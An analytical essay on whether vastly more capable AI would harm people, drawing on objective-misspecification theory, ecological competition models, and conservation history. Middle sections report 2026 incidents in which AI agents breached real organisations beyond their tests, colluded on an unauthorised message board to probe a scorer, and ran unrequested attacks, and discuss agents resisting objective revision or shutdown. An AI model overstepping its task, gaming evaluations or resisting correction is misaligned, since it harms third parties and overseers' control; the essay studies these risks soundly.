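The model also allows two remedies. One is to stop the agent from changing anything its objective doesn't mention, so that any gain by its own measure is a real gain. In the ten-unit example, this would leave the agent with nothing to do, because every unit of A comes out of B. The other is to let people keep revising the objective so that it always covers whatever would currently benefit them most for the resources used. In the example, they would have the agent increase A until the split is even and then tell it to stop. This second remedy works if the agent doesn't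 waste the resources it takes and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. The agent must also let people revise its objective, which an agent maximising A has some reason to prevent.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare an incompetent agent with a competent one that has the wrong objective. A humanoid robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective may change the world so much that people can't live in it. In their model, random behaviour is safe, and the wrong objective leads to catastrophe because the agent is competent.

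They ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to pursue it safely. Their bound has the form

bits ≥ D / p

where *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome gives it the best chance. Naming one good outcome isn't enough, because it may be out of reach, so the objective has to cover a long list of alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes.

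Those figures depend on assumptions beyond the theorem itself. If a value below 0.5 counts as catastrophic, optimising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01 (the average plus half a standard deviation), and *p* is one in a billion, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the bound is only about 290 megabytes. This is a minimum, so the true requirement could be far higher, but whether it is prohibitive depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and they argue informally that it wouldn't help much.

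They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information about people's preferences is available, there is an objective and a limit on capability that together leave people better off than they would be without the agent. Similarly, the agent in the ten-unit example is useful up to the even split and harmful once it goes far enough past it.

### What it would cost to spare people

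In the ten-unit example, people need 2 units of B, a fifth of the budget, to stay at their baseline. A superintelligence might have a far larger budget. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that collected all the rest would give up almost nothing. Some optimists infer that superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that an indifferent agent has no reason to spare people just because doing so would take few resources. He compared Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion, which is about $77. Arnault could easily send you $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to. Similarly, an agent that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors gets slightly more energy if it leaves no gap for Earth, and if it doesn't care about anything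 on Earth, it has no reason to leave one. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* quotes this conclusion about superintelligences that "don't care about you" and agrees with it.

This argument needs at least one agent that wants all the energy it can get. An AI that wanted only a single solar panel would bother nobody. But if such an agent is completely indifferent to humans, Yudkowsky is right, because it would have no reason to leave them even a small amount of energy.

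The AI researcher Paul Christiano and others reply that an AI may not be completely indifferent to people. If it would give up so little by sparing them, it would do so even if it cared about them only slightly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state seeking power won't necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of their people.

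How much care is enough depends on how the agent values other things. Suppose it now maximises √A + *w*√B, where *w* is the weight it gives to B. With ten units to divide, *w* must be at least 0.5 for people to keep the 2 units of B that hold them at their baseline. With a billion units, a *w* slightly below 1/20,000 would be enough, which supports Christiano's reply. But if the agent values every unit of A equally and maximises A + *w*B instead, any *w* below 1 leaves people with no B, however large the budget is. Slight care therefore protects people if the agent values each extra unit of other things less as it gets more, or if it will give up a small fixed amount of other things for their survival.

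Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, warns that getting an AI's values 90% right may be no better than dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly. The comparison fits an agent whose values omit B altogether, but not one that gives every good some weight, with diminishing returns, when resources are abundant.

Sparing people would mean giving up some sunlight, and it could also be risky. Bostrom mentions that people might threaten the agent, for example by trying to switch it off. A cautious agent would consider that risk when deciding whether to spare them. The risk would shrink as the capability gap widened, because people could do less to harm the agent. A larger gap may therefore make it both easier for the agent to take everything and safer for it to leave people alone, and only its objectives determine which it does.

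### Harm by error

Someone who is fond of ants tries to move a nest to drier ground, but she has misread the map, and the new site floods. Her only aim was to help the ants, so this is harm without a conflict of objectives.

A person digging with a trowel can drown one ant colony by misreading a map, but if she has a fleet of diggers and a contract to protect every nest in the county, the same mistake can drown them all. Greater capability should also make her less likely to misread the map. If an agent makes *n* decisions, each with a probability *p* of a harmful mistake that does damage *d* on average, the expected damage is *n* × *p* × *d*. Skill reduces *p*, but people give more work and wider access to a system that makes fewer mistakes, which raises *n* and perhaps *d*. If *d* stays the same, a system that errs a tenth as often but makes a hundred times as many decisions will do ten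 times as much expected damage.

The average also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may happen together if important institutions rely on the same models. A health service may cope with one wrong prescription a day for a thousand days, but perhaps not with a thousand in one afternoon. Sienicki and Sienicki are also concerned about the "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and how well people can monitor and interrupt them. There is no agreed measure of either. Still, a mistake is usually less harmful if somebody catches it early, and a party that is far less capable may not recognise one.

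From the outside, it can be hard to tell an error from indifference. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as possible, which led to deforestation in new environments. An observer who saw only the stumps couldn't tell whether the agent didn't care about keeping the forest or was wrong about how quickly trees grow back. The difference matters for prevention, because better information would help in the second case but not in the first.

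### The motives behind two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The misconfiguration helped turn an exercise into a real intrusion. The models need not have been hostile to the organisations. They may have mistaken them for practice targets, or they may have recognised that the targets were real and carried on out of indifference, because their task was to break in. The breaches alone don't show which explanation is right, and the answer could differ between models.

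That same month, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

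If METR is right, the agents were not trying to hurt Hugging Face, but they were willing to break into its systems to learn something about their own test. The company was in much the same position as the ants on the building plot. The agents' behavior also fits the theory of instrumental convergence. Tarsney shows that extra information never reduces an agent's options if the agent gives up nothing to get it. An agent that gives no weight to the damage it does to others will treat information as having no downside, even when getting it harms someone else.

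METR's conclusion about motive is an inference, so "seemed" is an appropriate word. An agent's messages and written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour. A wish to understand the scorer could be a step towards cheating or an attempt to find out what the task required. The agents in both incidents were in tests of hacking, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often systems with other jobs would do something similar.

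Still, the Hugging Face attack weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's moral answers, which he made in a paper dated the month before. The attack involved different models and did not come close to disempowering humanity, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that answers moral questions well will respect other people's property when it works as an agent on a long task.

Later reports add cases but don't settle the question of motive. In September, Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested,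 on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference suggests that more capable systems may do more harm, but because the figures count only completed attacks, they don't show whether the newer model was more willing to attack or only better at succeeding.

### Capability without goals

Gallow asks why a superintelligence couldn't play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting anything. He sets the question aside, but others have tried to design such a system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so that the system wouldn't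 give a confident answer where several theories fit. Researchers could use it to speed up their work. It could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

If such a system had no goals, instrumental convergence wouldn't apply to it. It would have no use for more electricity and no reason to resist being switched off, so it wouldn't become anyone's rival. It is an open question whether developers can train a system to predict the world extremely well without also giving it goals. If they can, the system could far exceed us in knowledge and reasoning without that difference by itself creating conflict.

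A system that only answers questions could still harm people who act on its mistakes. If it wrongly recommends a drug, the more people trust it, the more of them will take the drug. Reporting its uncertainty would help, but only if doctors read the report and the system estimates that uncertainty accurately.

Somebody could also turn the system into an agent, as developers already do with language models. Companies have a strong reason to, because a system that acts by itself can replace more human labour than one that only gives advice. So a design like Bengio's protects people only while its owners leave it unchanged.

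Finally, the people who use the system have goals of their own. A correct answer about how to make a vaccine or a weapon is useful to whoever gets it. If only one company or government had access to the system, it would become far more capable than everyone else. Others would then be vulnerable to what that company or government chose to do, even though the system itself had no goals.

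## Competition between unequal species

An indifferent party becomes dangerous to a weaker one when both need the same thing. Ecologists have studied this situation for about a century, and much of their evidence comes from plants and single-celled animals, which have no plans or ill will. Ecological models therefore show what a superior competitor can do to an inferior one through shared needs alone.

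### The competition equations

The standard model is a pair of formulas called the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. With 1 for the weaker species and 2 for the stronger, they are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + aN₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + bN₁) / K₂)

Each line gives the speed at which a population grows or shrinks. *N* is the number of individuals, and *r* is how fast the population would grow with plenty of room. *K* is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment can support without the other species. The competition coefficient *a* is the effect of one individual of the stronger species on the weaker species, measured in individuals of the weaker. If *a* is 0.1, ten individuals of the stronger species use up as much of the weaker species' room as one more individual of the weaker species would. The coefficient *b* is the weaker species' effect on the stronger,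 measured in the same way.

*Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion in a population of two interacting species* treats these coefficients as a measure of niche overlap, which is how much two species depend on the same limited resources. K₁ is also the baseline for the weaker species when the two species don't interact.

Suppose the weaker species has a carrying capacity of 100 and no effect on the stronger one, so *b* is zero. The stronger species grows to its own carrying capacity, K₂. The weaker species then settles at 100 − aK₂, or dies out if that is zero or less.

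| Stronger species' K | Weaker species, *a* = 0.1 | Weaker species, *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 100 |
| 900 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

Without overlap, the weaker species will still number 100 even if the stronger one is a million times as numerous. But with any fixed overlap, however small, a large enough gap in carrying capacity drives the weaker species out. If *a* were only 0.001, the stronger species would need a carrying capacity of 100,000 to drive out the weaker one.

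The two species in this example differ in numbers, and a more capable species isn't always more numerous. It may find more food and so have a higher *K*, or each individual may eat more, which would lower *K* and raise *a*. Breeding rates affect how soon the two species reach their final numbers here, but not what those numbers are. The equations also leave out chance. A real population of 10 could easily die out in one bad winter, so the weaker species would be in danger well before the stronger one reached 1,000.

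The coefficient *a* can be calculated from what each species eats. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* multiplies how much the weaker species gains from each resource by how fast the stronger species depletes it, then adds up the results. A resource that only one species uses adds nothing. If both species live on a single resource and each individual of the stronger species uses three times as much as one of the weaker, *a* is 3. If the stronger species mostly eats food that the weaker one doesn't use, *a* may be tiny even though the stronger species eats far more in total.

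### Exclusion and coexistence

In the 1930s, the Russian biologist Georgii Gause tested such predictions on *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that he grew in glass tubes and fed on bacteria. *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each thrived alone. When he put them together, *P. aurelia* all but eliminated *P. caudatum* in about three weeks, although *P. aurelia* has less than half the volume.

Gause then grew *P. caudatum*, the loser, with a third species, *P. bursaria*, and both survived. *P. caudatum* fed mostly on bacteria in the upper part of the tube, and *P. bursaria* fed mostly on yeast near the bottom. But they still competed, and according to textbook accounts, each reached only about a third of the density it had reached alone.

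Results like the first one led to the competitive exclusion principle, under which two species competing for exactly the same resources cannot stably coexist, other things being equal. When one resource limits them both, theory predicts that the species that can survive on the lowest level of it will win. When two resources limit them, they can coexist only if each species can survive on less of one resource than its rival can. A species that needed less of every shared resource would therefore drive out a rival that had no other resource. An inferior competitor may still survive if it is better at reaching empty ground, because it can breed there before the superior one arrives.

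The ecologist Peter Chesson worked out how different two species must be to coexist. His condition compares their niche overlap, ρ, with their fitness ratio, κ, which measures how much better one species copes with competition overall. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* states the condition as

ρ < κ < 1/ρ

Two species with a niche overlap of 0.5 can coexist only if neither has more than twice the other's competitive fitness. With an overlap of 0.1, one can have up to ten times the other's fitness. As the overlap approaches 1, only equally good competitors can coexist, and as it approaches zero, species can coexist despite almost any difference in fitness.

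*Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence* calculates both quantities from competition coefficients. In the notation used above, ρ is √(ab) and κ is (K₂/K₁) × √(a/b). If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the overlap is 0.1 and the fitness ratio is K₂/K₁. The weaker species then disappears when the stronger one's carrying capacity is ten times its own, which is also where it reached zero in the table. Chesson's condition can't be applied to the table itself because *b* is zero there, which makes the overlap zero even when the stronger species wipes out the weaker one. His overlap describes how much two species limit each other, so it can be low even when one severely limits the other.

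### Whether overlap stays the same as the gap grows

In the table, *a* stays fixed while the stronger species becomes more numerous. Suppose instead that *a* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 as K₂ rises from 500 to 1,000, because the stronger species has found other food. The weaker species then stays at 50. If *a* rises to 0.2 as K₂ doubles, the pressure on the weaker species is twice what is needed to eliminate it. A widening gap may therefore do no further harm, or do harm faster than the table suggests, depending on how the stronger species uses its advantage.

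Carnivores are a useful test case because they differ greatly in size and often kill one another. In *Interspecific Killing among Mammalian Carnivores*, Palomares and Caro (1999) counted 97 pairs of species in which one killed the other. In some species, such killings accounted for up to 68% of known deaths.

Emiliano Donadio and Steven Buskirk found that carnivores attacked other carnivores most often when their body sizes differed moderately and their diets overlapped extensively, according to the press report *Which Carnivores Kill Other Carnivores* (2006). A wider size gap therefore does not always mean more danger. *Dietary partitioning of Australia's two marsupial hypercarnivores* (Andersen, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work showing that aggression is most intense when the larger predator is two to five times as big as the smaller.

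Donadio and Buskirk explain this by diet, which gives the larger animal a reason to attack, and relative size, which affects the risk. An animal of nearly equal size is dangerous to attack, however similar its diet. A moderately smaller one is still large enough to compete for food but can be beaten at low risk. A much smaller animal would be even easier to kill, but it tends to eat different food, so there is less reason to kill it.

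The diets of four predators near Mount Everest loosely fit this explanation. *Dietary and temporal partitioning facilitates coexistence of sympatric carnivores* compares these diets using an index from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The size ratios below come from the body weights it lists.

| Pair | Weight of larger ÷ smaller | Diet overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Snow leopard and wolf | 1.0–1.5 | 0.95 |
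| Wolf and lynx | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| Snow leopard and lynx | 2.0–2.9 | 0.67 |
| Lynx and red fox | 2.8 | 0.97 |
| Wolf and red fox | 5.5 | 0.60 |
| Snow leopard and red fox | 5.7–8.2 | 0.53 |

The two most unequal pairs have the lowest dietary overlap, but even they score above half on the overlap index. The lynx and the fox have almost the same diet, although they differ more in weight than the wolf and the lynx do. So a size gap tends to reduce overlap without removing it, and a larger gap does not always mean less overlap.

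Overlap can also fall because the stronger species keeps the weaker one from some of its food. Andersen and colleagues examined the droppings of Tasmanian devils, which weigh 5 to 14 kilograms, and spotted-tailed quolls, which weigh 0.9 to 5. Their diets overlapped extensively, but the quolls ate more small mammals, reptiles and insects. In the drier east of Tasmania, where a contagious cancer had killed many of the devils, the quolls ate more large mammals. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of devils may have left the quolls more to scavenge, though the cancer had spread along the same gradient as rainfall, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. If they are right, some of the difference in diet arose because the devils got to the large carcasses first. An observer who saw only that the two species ate different foods might not notice that the quolls were getting less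 than they would have without the devils.

Wolves and cougars in western North America also show that dietary overlap between competitors can change. Male cougars are typically the largest of these animals, but wolves live in groups and dominate the solitary cougars, whose kills they steal. *Diets, dominance hierarchies, and kleptoparasitism drive asymmetrical interactions between wolves and cougars* reports that after elk declined there, changes in diet cut the overlap between the two species by more than 15%, and cougar numbers stayed stable. Elk take longer to eat than deer, which gives wolves more time to find the carcass. The cougars could coexist with wolves partly because they had other prey.

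### How well the carnivore evidence holds up

Prugh and Sivy (2020), in *Enemies with benefits*, note that two earlier reviews, one by Palomares and Caro and one by Donadio and Buskirk, agree that killing is most common at intermediate size ratios. They also report Donadio and Buskirk's finding that killing is more frequent within a family, possibly because relatives have more similar niches. In Prugh and Sivy's own data, large members of the dog family were five times more likely to kill smaller members of their family than to kill animals of other families, according to the University of Washington's *Fatal attraction* (2020). Large cats showed no such preference, though they should have if similar niches were the main reason for killing.

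A stronger challenge comes from Curveira-Santos, Gigliotti and colleagues (2022), who collected online photographs of African carnivores attacking one another for *Broad aggressive interactions among African carnivores suggest intraguild killing is driven by more than competition*. They found nearly twice as many killing relationships between species as the main reviews had listed, over a wider range of size ratios than a theory based on competition predicts. Large cats in particular attacked carnivores of many sizes. Some of these attacks may have been ordinary hunting or chance encounters. Because people are more likely to photograph and post dramatic attacks, the pictures show that each kind of attack happens but are a poor guide to how often.

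A much smaller carnivore is therefore less likely to be killed as a competitor, but it may still be killed as food. The peak at moderate size differences also describes which animals attack which, whereas the equations describe how many survive. An animal that is never attacked can still starve if a larger one has eaten its prey.

The number of stronger species also affects the danger to weaker ones. Prugh and Sivy combined 256 studies and found that large carnivores caused about a third of deaths among smaller ones. The share of smaller carnivores killed by larger ones rose from 10.6% where there were two large species to 25.5% where there were three. The University of Washington attributes this to the predators' different ways of hunting, since an animal that can outrun one may not escape another that stalks it. Smaller carnivores also eat from the carcasses that large ones leave behind,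 which Prugh and Sivy estimate supply 30% of their diet. But scavenging brings them close to the animal that made the kill, which may increase the danger.

### Harm that benefits nobody

Ecologists call a relationship amensalism when one species harms another and gains nothing from it. For example, cattle walking across a meadow may crush the eggs of a ground-nesting bird. The cattle eat grass and the bird eats insects, so they don't compete for food, and the cattle don't benefit from destroying the eggs.

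Some killings of weasels may be of this kind. *Lethal interactions among forest‐grouse predators are numerous, motivated by hunger and carcasses* reports that in Belarus, 51 of 54 weasels killed by other predators had not been eaten. Predators hunting small mammals in grass may have killed them by mistake, pouncing on something they could hear but not see. But weasels hunt small mammals too, so a fox that leaves a weasel uneaten may still benefit from having one fewer competitor, though the carcass alone can't establish whether it did.

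The worked example with *b* at zero also describes amensalism. The weaker species has no effect on the stronger, so the stronger gains nothing by removing it. Competition between very unequal species can come close to this, since a few small animals hardly reduce a large herd's food. The herd then gains almost nothing by driving the small animals out, but doing so does not harm it either.

This also limits what we can infer from separate diets. The rule that a gap between species cannot cause exclusion without overlap holds only when *a* is zero, and *a* includes every way in which one species lowers the other's numbers. If cattle trample the bird's eggs, *a* is above zero even if the two species never eat the same food. So the bird is safe from a larger herd only if the cattle also stay off its nesting ground.

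### Whether AI resembles an invasive species

Bengio and colleagues, who proposed the Scientist AI, use ecology to argue that agents with goals would be dangerous. In considering whether people and superintelligent AI could reach a mutually beneficial agreement, they compare the AI to an invasive species with large advantages over a native one. The native species tends to end up in a diminished role, if it survives at all. They accept that groups of people and even different species often cooperate, and they say a predator can't hunt its prey to extinction because it needs the prey to survive. But they argue that predators and prey occupy different niches, whereas AI systems "are explicitly designed to occupy ours" by doing what people have traditionally done.

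This improves on the short argument from a second, more capable species because it gives a reason to expect conflict. In terms of the equations, Bengio and colleagues claim that *a* will be well above zero and that the gap will be large. If they are right on both points, the model predicts at least serious harm to people, even if the AI systems are not hostile.

But "niche" has two meanings here. In ecology, a species' niche includes the food, space and other conditions it needs to survive. Bengio and colleagues are talking about the work people do. A program that takes over an accountant's work doesn't consume the food she needs, and if she had enough money without working, she might be glad of the free time. Losing the work threatens her needs because her fees paid for her food. How badly she does therefore depends on who receives the income from the program and whether she gets any of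 it, whereas a native plant displaced by an invasive one can't be compensated with a share of the gains.

AI systems don't eat, so they have no use for crops or fish. They need chips, electricity, and land for buildings and power stations. People also need electricity and land, but they can live without AI chips. By the method in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, only the resources that people need and AI systems deplete would add to *a*. The list of such resources is shorter than it is for two species of grazing animal, but it includes things that people can't easily do without. A system with an open-ended goal could make the list longer, for example by covering farmland with solar panels.

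The need for power and chips also limits how many AI systems there can be. Unlike an invasive plant, which spreads its own seeds, a program can run only where there is a computer for it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system can copy itself only as far as computing resources allow, and that it would still depend on human labour if robots weren't advanced enough. As long as people make the chips and run the power stations, they have some control over AI's carrying capacity. But Bengio and colleagues also argue that an AI with a strong goal of self-preservation would have reason to end this dependence, so the limit might not last.

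AI systems also differ from invasive species in that people design them. Developers could concentrate on systems that do work no person can do, or build systems without goals, like the Scientist AI. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes mutualism under public rules, in which people and AI systems each supply what the other needs, as a better ecological model. But developers won't necessarily choose less overlap with human work. Companies can earn a great deal by automating work that people are already paid to do, so some deliberately aim for it.

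An introduced species doesn't always outcompete a native one. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* describes two small flowering plants that grow in the same patches of oak savanna, where the native one can drive out the other locally. In a controlled experiment, the native plant could increase from low numbers among the introduced one in both wet and dry soil. This doesn't refute Bengio and colleagues, who are writing about invaders with significant advantages, but it does mean that the advantage has to be shown separately, since a native species can be the better competitor even when the two overlap a great deal.

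The equations also treat K₁ as fixed, which is reasonable for a weed in a meadow but not for people. AI systems might help people grow more food or generate more electricity, which would raise the human carrying capacity even as the systems competed for the same resources. If AI systems used 50 units of electricity that people would otherwise have had, but helped to produce 80 more, people would have 30 units more than without AI. If the systems grew and used 200, people would have 120 fewer, unless production had grown as well. New power stations can meet some of that demand, but they take land from other uses.

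## What happened to those who met a far more capable party

The competition equations describe what a stronger species does to a weaker one while the stronger species' needs stay the same. But what people want from other animals has often changed, sometimes within a lifetime, without people becoming less capable. History can therefore serve as a rough test of whether the capability gap settles what happens to the weaker party. If it does, a change in the stronger party's aims should make little difference, but if the aims matter more, the outcome should change with them.

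### What people wanted from the species that declined

IPBES, a body of more than 130 governments that assesses the state of nature, finished its first global assessment in 2019. *Nature's Dangerous Decline 'Unprecedented'; Species Extinction Rates 'Accelerating'* (IPBES, 2019) reports that human activity has driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the sixteenth century, and that about a million animal and plant species are now at risk. The assessment ranks five direct causes of change in nature. People's goals differ from one cause to the next.

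| Rank | Cause | What people usually want | How the species is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes in land and sea use | The place where it lives | Rivalry over space |
| 2 | Direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging | The animal or plant itself | Rivalry over its body |
| 3 | Climate change | Energy, transport, food | Side effect |
| 4 | Pollution | Goods that leave waste behind | Side effect |
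| 5 | Invasive alien species | Trade and travel, sometimes the newcomer itself | Mostly side effect |

The list of causes does not include hostility. A farmer who shoots a wolf usually wants to protect his sheep, which makes him the wolf's rival. The two leading causes are both forms of rivalry, because the same land can't be both a forest and a soya field, and a whaler takes the body the whale needs to live. Not all deaths from these causes involve rivalry, though. Fishing also unintentionally kills dolphins in nets set for tuna.

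Three years later, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) published a fuller statistical analysis, *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*. They screened more than 45,000 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two of the five causes. They then ranked the causes by which tended to have the greater effect when compared in pairs. Land and sea use came first, exploitation second and pollution third, though the first two were too close to separate with confidence. At sea, exploitation came first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the comparisons went against the overall order, so the ranking is a poor guide to why any particular species is declining. Most of the studies also did not cover anything before 1970.

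Both rankings measure damage to nature in general, of which extinction is the extreme case. Invasive species come last in the 2019 list, but IPBES found in a separate 2023 assessment that they had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions. Many of these extinctions happened on islands, where rats from visiting ships ate the eggs of ground-nesting birds. The sailors wanted nothing from the birds and may never have seen them.

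Bengio and colleagues cite today's extinctions as an example of how an immense imbalance of power can cause harm without any intention to do so. The list of causes supports their point about intention, but it doesn't follow that damage simply grows with capability. IPBES notes that new technology has reduced the damage in some cases and increased it in others. Nature is also generally declining more slowly on land that Indigenous peoples manage. The gap in intelligence between people and other animals is the same there as anywhere, but the people use the land differently. Remoteness may explain part of the slower decline, since land that few outsiders want would suffer less whoever managed it.

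### Mountain gorillas

Russell named his gorilla problem after animals whose survival depends on human decisions. Those decisions changed for mountain gorillas around 1980, and counts exist from before and after. Mountain gorillas live in two places: the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and the Bwindi forest, mostly in Uganda.

*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Virunga population fell from 275 to 254 in the decade after 1971, as people cleared forest and poached. Governments and conservation groups then stepped up patrols, local education and veterinary care, and began to bring in tourists. The population rose to 320 by 1989 and 380 by 2003, despite wars in the region. It was estimated at 639 to 669 in 2015 and 2016, according to *Ecological drivers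 of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif*. Adding a 2018 count at Bwindi brought the world total to 1,063. Preliminary results of a new census show further growth, according to a Ugandan official cited in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

The Virungas also provide something close to a controlled experiment. Some gorilla groups are used to people, so guards can follow them all day and vets can treat them. Other groups in the same forest get only ordinary patrols, though even these have more than 20 times the global average number of staff for the area. Between 1967 and 2008, the closely guarded gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, while the others declined by 0.7% a year. Robbins and colleagues attribute up to 40% of the difference to veterinary treatment and most of the rest to better protection from poachers. They found that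 food supply, group size and chance explained little of it.

The gap in capability between people and gorillas was the same for the gorillas that declined as for those that increased. The gorillas that increased had more help from people who wanted them alive. Poachers were still active, but other people protected the gorillas from them, so humanity did not act as a single party in this case.

People killed 26 of the guarded gorillas during the study, and their motives were also mixed. Militiamen shot 15. Villagers or poachers killed eight, for reasons that included capturing infants as pets, protecting crops and getting meat. The other three died in snares that poachers had set for other animals.

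A second subspecies, Grauer's gorilla, lives in eastern Congo, where its numbers have fallen by roughly 60% in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. These figures come from *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), published by Senckenberg, a German institute, about a study led by one of its researchers. The threats include mining, expanding farms and armed conflict. Numbers have held roughly steady in a few places, including some community-managed forests. Both subspecies have therefore faced humans over the same decades, but only the first has grown in number.

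### Whales

As long as people wanted whales' bodies, better equipment led whalers to kill more whales. Nineteenth-century whalers in sailing ships mostly caught slow species such as right whales. Steamships and explosive harpoons then brought blue and fin whales within reach, and whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century.

The populations below had different histories after people stopped hunting them.

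| Population | Before hunting | Lowest | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpbacks, eastern Australia | 26,000 | 200–500 (1962) | Over 24,000 (2015) |
| Humpbacks, Brazil | About 27,000 | About 450 (1950s) | 25,000 |
| Southern right whales, southwest Atlantic | About 58,000 | Under 2,000 (1830s) | About 4,700 |

The Australian figures are from the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *8.3.7 Humpback whales*. The Brazilian figures are from Science News' *Humpback whales in the South Atlantic have recovered from near-extinction*, which puts the population at about 93% of its level before hunting. The right whale estimates are from *Historical reconstruction of the population dynamics of southern right whales*. The estimate for the years before hunting is very uncertain, ranging from about 33,000 to 101,000.

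Humpback whales began to recover before the moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, although people often date the recovery of whales from the moratorium. Governments agreed to protect humpbacks in the mid-1960s, according to *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation*. *Alternative method for assessment of southwestern Atlantic humpback whale population status* describes how Soviet ships still caught humpbacks from the Brazilian population into the early 1970s. Lab Manager's *Humpback Whale Population on the Rise After Near-Miss with Extinction* treats the moratorium as a further safeguard.

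If the eastern Australian humpback population grew at a constant rate from 1962 to 2015, it numbered between 1,700 and 2,900 in 1986. It would already have grown six- to ninefold by then, and about another eight- to fourteenfold by 2015. The real growth was surely less regular, but the 1986 moratorium on commercial whaling can't have started it.

These humpbacks may now outnumber their population before whaling. Human Progress, quoting ABC Australia, gives a preliminary estimate of more than 50,000 in 2024, about 20,000 more than before whaling. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the estimate. Part of the surplus may exist because whalers also depleted other whale species, which, according to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, left the humpbacks with little competition for food.

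Right whales show that a population can remain far below its former size decades after people decide to protect it. They gained legal protection in 1935, three decades before humpbacks, but the southwest Atlantic population is still at about 9% of its former size. Flinders University's *Wave of hope as whales return* (2025) puts the Australian population at 16% to 26% of its former size and reports that the number of calves fell from 222 in 2016 to 200 in 2024.

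People can also harm a species they no longer hunt. Humpbacks in the North Pacific increased from about 16,900 in 2002 to 33,500 in 2012, then fell to 26,700 by 2021. *Bellwethers of change* links the fall to a loss of prey and to the marine heatwave of 2014 to 2016, the strongest yet recorded. To the extent that human emissions made the heatwave worse, people harmed these whales again, this time as a side effect.

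Whales recovered partly because campaigners who cared about them helped to bring about the moratorium, and partly because fewer people needed whale products. New technology had made whaling deadlier, and by the 1960s whalers were running out of whales. Technology later helped to make whaling unnecessary too, as manufacturers could now make soap, margarine and lubricants from other oils.

### Unwanted animals that thrive and welcome ones that don't

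People have been more hostile to the brown rat than to most other animals. It spread from Asia around the world on ships and lives in most large cities, where people have poisoned and trapped it for centuries. Rats persist because they breed quickly and eat what people throw away, so if a city kills rats but leaves out rubbish, the survivors still have food. Crows also do well on rubbish. In Tokyo, their numbers fell after the city began trapping them in 2001 and residents covered more of their rubbish with nets.

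People can eradicate rats from a place if it is small enough and they are willing to pay. In 2018 conservationists declared the remote island of South Georgia free of rodents, after helicopters had dropped poisoned bait to save the island's birds. Even a huge gap in capability combined with hostility doesn't guarantee that the weaker party loses. The outcome may depend on whether the stronger party can attack everywhere at once, and on what the attack costs.

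Rats as a species are doing far better than they would have without people, since there would be none in London or New York. But not every rat is better off. Some are killed by poison that causes internal bleeding, which is a bad way to die and isn't reflected in population counts. For an argument about human survival, the number of survivors matters a great deal, but so does what their lives are like.

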